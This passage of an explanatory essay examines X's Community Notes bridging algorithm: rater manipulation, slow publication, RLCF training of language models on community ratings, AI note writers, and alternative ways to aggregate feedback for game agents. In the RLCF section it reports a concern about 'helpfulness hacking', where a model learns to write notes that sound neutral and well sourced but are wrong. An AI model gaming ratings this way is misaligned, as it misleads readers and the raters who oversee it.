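B passes the 0.40 threshold and A does not. More raters from the first camp would not help A, as long as zero stays halfway between the camps.

That condition matters because the program chooses where zero goes. If it put the first camp at +0.2 and the second at −1.8, A's helpfulness would be 0.62 and B's would still be 0.5, so A would win, as it does with averaging. The penalty on raters' viewpoints favours such a shift, since the total penalty is smaller when the 900 raters are near zero than when the 100 are. The heavier penalty on helpfulness usually works against it, because the shift would raise the scores of notes the first camp favours and lower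 those of notes the second favours, spreading the scores further apart. A very lopsided pool of raters could still weaken the protection that bridging gives a minority.

The penalty on helpfulness also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. Note B would therefore need 36 real ratings before its score reached 0.40. This stops a few friends from getting a note published, but it also delays good notes.

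### Good notes that arrive late

The notes that X shows are mostly accurate, at least on subjects where experts can check them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Miller and colleagues run Community Notes, but they did not conduct the study. Notes about a politician's motives or a battle still in progress would be harder to check.

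In a survey by Wojcik and colleagues, Twitter users who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than users who saw no note. For notes chosen by a simple rule that 84% of ratings had to be helpful, the figure was 22%. But the researchers also used this survey to pick the best of several algorithms, so luck may have inflated the 41% figure. In their next survey, with new notes, the figure for bridging was 26%, and they did not test the simple rule again.

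X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 74% of misleading posts with an accurate note never displayed it. Coverage was worse during two hurricanes in 2024, when only 10% of a sample of popular false claims about the storms received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours, according to ISD's *The trust consensus paradox*.

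Studies that Laprevotte cites found that about 80% of a post's engagement happens before a note appears. A study that Miller and colleagues cite found that reposts fall by 46% once a note is attached. If reposts follow the same timing as other engagement, a typical note prevents only about 9% of a post's total reposts.

Some of the delay has little to do with disagreement. Laprevotte found that about a third of 529,847 notes that failed only on helpfulness had good enough ratings but too few of them. He proposes publishing a note once its support is stronger than that of several notes X has already published. In a replay of past data, this rule added 35,945 notes, and raters judged them about as good as the notes that only X's rule had published. When both rules published the same note, his did so a median of only 0.9 hours sooner.

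### Blocking a note

A faction from one camp can't easily get a note published on its own, but it may be able to block one, just as about 5% of LambdaMOO's characters could block a ballot. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a note that corrected a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy and drugs. X was showing the note three hours after somebody proposed it. The account behind the story then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers to its Telegram channel to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. The investigators found at least twenty more such appeals from that channel and one other. They couldn't see who followed the appeals, so some of these notes may have failed because of honest ratings.

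X's defence against bad raters resembles the accuracy score that League of Legends gave its jurors. In the 2022 version, the program made a provisional decision on each note, dropped raters whose early ratings had matched those decisions less than 66% of the time, and refitted the model. Like the filters for chatbot trolls, this screening can remove honest dissenters.

Truong and colleagues ran X's code on simulated raters and found that this filter works until there are too many bad raters. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, they shifted the consensus so far that the program no longer classified them as outliers and published no helpful notes. When bad raters targeted only notes with a particular leaning, between 5% and 20% of raters were enough to suppress those notes.

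Recruiting 12% of X's raters would mean finding 180,000 people, but a campaign against a single note may only have to outnumber the few dozen who rated it honestly. The simulation also depends on assumptions about how people rate. In realistic conditions, the simulated system suppressed more than 40% of helpful notes even when every rater was honest.

A few people can have a large influence without conspiring. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, reran the algorithm without the ten most active of about 1.3 million raters. Of 152,565 published notes, 4,587, or 3%, disappeared. Very active raters were also more partisan than others. Some notes may have disappeared only because they lost ratings and fell below the threshold, but that is still a lot of influence for ten people. The ten may just be enthusiasts, like Cobot's User M.

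### Training models to write notes

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), a group that included members of X's Community Notes team, propose using these ratings to train language models. They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). First, the developer trains a reward model to predict how different types of rater would judge a draft note. A program then combines the predicted ratings into an expected value of i_n, the note's general helpfulness. Finally, the developer trains the language model to write drafts that score well. With the numbers from the earlier example, a draft like A would earn 0.3 and one like B 0.5, so the model would learn to write for both camps. People would still rate the finished notes and decide which ones X shows.

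Li and colleagues warn that a model could learn to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong, which they call "helpfulness hacking". It might also settle on a bland style that offends nobody, so they suggest rewarding unusual approaches as well as high scores. They also worry that AI would produce more notes than volunteers could rate.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the term RLCF in another sense, for training on signals from scientific citations. Those signals measure what a research community pays attention to, but a paper can collect citations without winning over its opponents.

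X began allowing AI to write Community Notes in September 2025. Two researchers behind the RLCF proposal then tested an AI note writer of their own, as Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. They used 108,169 ratings to compare the 1,614 notes it posted over three months with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts. After adjusting for differences between raters and between notes, the AI's notes scored about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. The AI's notes did better overall, but they gained little support from right-leaning raters, who liked them least.

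X published 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the human ones. The AI was at a disadvantage because it could write a note only after enough users had asked for one, and late notes get fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes averaged 0.21 and the human ones 0.18. This is good evidence that a language model can write notes people find helpful, but not that RLCF works, because Li and Bakker used instructions, web searches and filters rather than training the model on the ratings.

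X's own AI writer comes closer to the proposal. It uses two versions of the language model Grok, and X trained one of them further on Community Notes data to write the kind of notes people had found helpful. Miller and colleagues do not say that this training used reinforcement learning or a bridging reward, and they report the two versions' results together. In June 2026 the system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those X published. The number of notes published each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

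That is a large gain in coverage, but it is less clear whether the notes are as accurate as before, because the 97% figure dates from before the AI writers. X's system is also good at avoiding notes that are likely to fail. One model predicts which posts will end up with a published note, others reject drafts that raters probably won't like, and another deletes notes with poor early ratings, sometimes after only three. Like VACnet's conviction rate, its success rate therefore measures how well it predicts the raters' judgments, not whether those judgments are right.

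The volunteer raters seem to be coping with the extra notes. According to the R Street Institute (2026), a think tank, AI notes needed 304 ratings for each successful correction, compared with 908 for human notes. The effect on people who write notes is less clear. On 42% of posts with a published note, only AI had proposed one. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people were satisfied with the AI's version, but some may have stopped trying to compete.

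X also uses feedback without retraining a model in its Collaborative Notes, which *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines. An experienced writer flags a post, an AI drafts a note, and other contributors rate the draft and suggest changes. The AI then revises it. Contributors can explain in a written suggestion what is wrong with the note, which they cannot do with a rating alone.

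### Other ways to combine judgements

Bridging is one of several aggregation rules a developer could use when a single answer has to serve everyone. Separate policies like Cobot's don't help in that case, and neither does a transferable vote, which needs several seats to fill. The table shows how notes A and B score under bridging and some alternatives. The bridging score is the average of the two camps' approval rates, which ranks the notes in the same order as their helpfulness scores.

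| Rule | Note A | Note B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all 1,000 raters | 82% | 70% |
| Bridging, with zero midway between the camps | 50% | 70% |
| Approval in the less satisfied camp | 10% | 70% |
| Jury with six members from each camp | 50% | 70% |
| Jury with ten members from the first camp and two from the second | 77% | 70% |

Standard preference training pools everybody's choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that when raters differ in ways not captured in the reward model's inputs, the model ranks answers much like a Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every rival they rank below it. Suppose 60 people rank three answers X, Y, Z and 40 rank them Y, Z, X. Answer Y wins with 140 points to X's 120, although 60% of people prefer X. This rule can find an answer nearly everyone accepts, but people can gain by lying. If the 60 pretend to like Y least,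 Y falls to 80 points and X wins.

A developer can instead choose whatever is best for the worst-off group. This prevents a majority from sacrificing a minority, however small. But it can deny one group a large gain to give another a tiny one. If note C pleased 99% of the first camp and 69% of the second, this rule would select B, because 70% is more than 69%, while bridging would select C. The developer also has to decide which groups count, and any group on the list gains something close to a veto.

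Another option is to choose a jury of real people or simulated ones based on real people's ratings. A jury can include people who are affected by the AI's actions but rarely rate anything, such as newcomers to a game. However, whoever picks the jurors can determine the result. In the table, replacing four jurors from the second camp with four from the first changes the winner from B to A.

Some rules for combining feedback give users no reason to misreport what they want. Suppose five users want a chatbot's bluntness set at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a scale of 10. The average is 4, but the fifth user can raise it to 4.8 by asking for 10. The median, or middle value, stays at 4 whatever that user says above 4, and saying less than 4 could only move it further from what the user wants. The same reasoning applies to the other users, so nobody gains by lying. But the median ignores how strongly people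 feel and how far the minority's preferences are from the result. If 900 users want 2 and 100 want 9, the median is 2. It also gives no protection against someone with a thousand accounts, and it works only when the options lie along a single line and each person prefers values closer to their favourite.

### When opposing camps agree

Agreement between two camps is better evidence than agreement within one because the camps are less likely to share a prejudice, though they still may. In City of Heroes, heroes and villains fought each other, but both denounced Twixt. A bridging rule would have counted that as unusually broad support for their customs, including the doubtful custom against droning. *Community Notes by X*, an online essay, objects that agreement between left and right is a poor guide to quality on many questions. A developer would do better to ask chemists about a chemistry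 question, for example.

A true statement may also please only one side. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed 1.9 million notes and compared the viewpoints inferred by the model with political data from 13 countries. They found that the model identifies the main political divisions, so misleading posts on divisive subjects go uncorrected more often, including in recent elections in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. X could publish more notes on these subjects by lowering its threshold, but ISD suggests that people might then trust the system less.

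The model can fail to represent people whose concerns cut across the main division. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted it with two lines instead of one. The first still ran from left to right, while the second seemed to reflect trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on the second line but only 11.7% of those that were most divisive on it. With only one line, agreement between two conservatives doesn't count as bridging a divide, even if one trusts health agencies and the other does not. Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge that some of the unpublished notes may simply have been worse, because their general helpfulness was low in both versions of the model.

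A second line would not help a minority that is small and spread evenly across the camps. Suppose an online world has two rival alliances, and 2% of the raters in each are newcomers. If every established player approves of robbing newcomers and every newcomer objects, approval is 98% in both alliances, and bridging would give the norm a very high score. The rule for the worst-off group would protect newcomers, but only if the developer had listed them as a group.

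Finally, an attacker can pose as a member of the opposing camp. The program infers a rater's camp only from past ratings, so he can create accounts that rate unrelated notes as the other side would, then use them to endorse a note for his own side. Laprevotte cites work showing that accounts can manipulate the algorithm this way. This takes more patience than flooding a poll, but players of online worlds have shown plenty of it. Second Life's griefers infiltrated the League that was hunting them, and a spy in an EVE alliance could also spend a year voting with his enemies.

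Nobody has tested bridging as a way to train an agent in any game from LambdaMOO to Counter-Strike. EVE Online would be an obvious place to try it because its alliances are real opponents, but a developer would have to collect ratings differently from Community Notes. Thousands of people can rate the same note on X, while only a few players may see an agent help a stranger or break a promise. The 2022 version of Community Notes ignored raters who had given fewer than ten ratings, and many of Cobot's trainers gave fewer than that in five months. A developer could get around this by recording what the agent does and showing the same recordings to members of rival alliances. Newcomers and players who belong to no alliance should see the recordings too, and the developer should report their ratings separately so that agreement between the alliances doesn't hide their objections.
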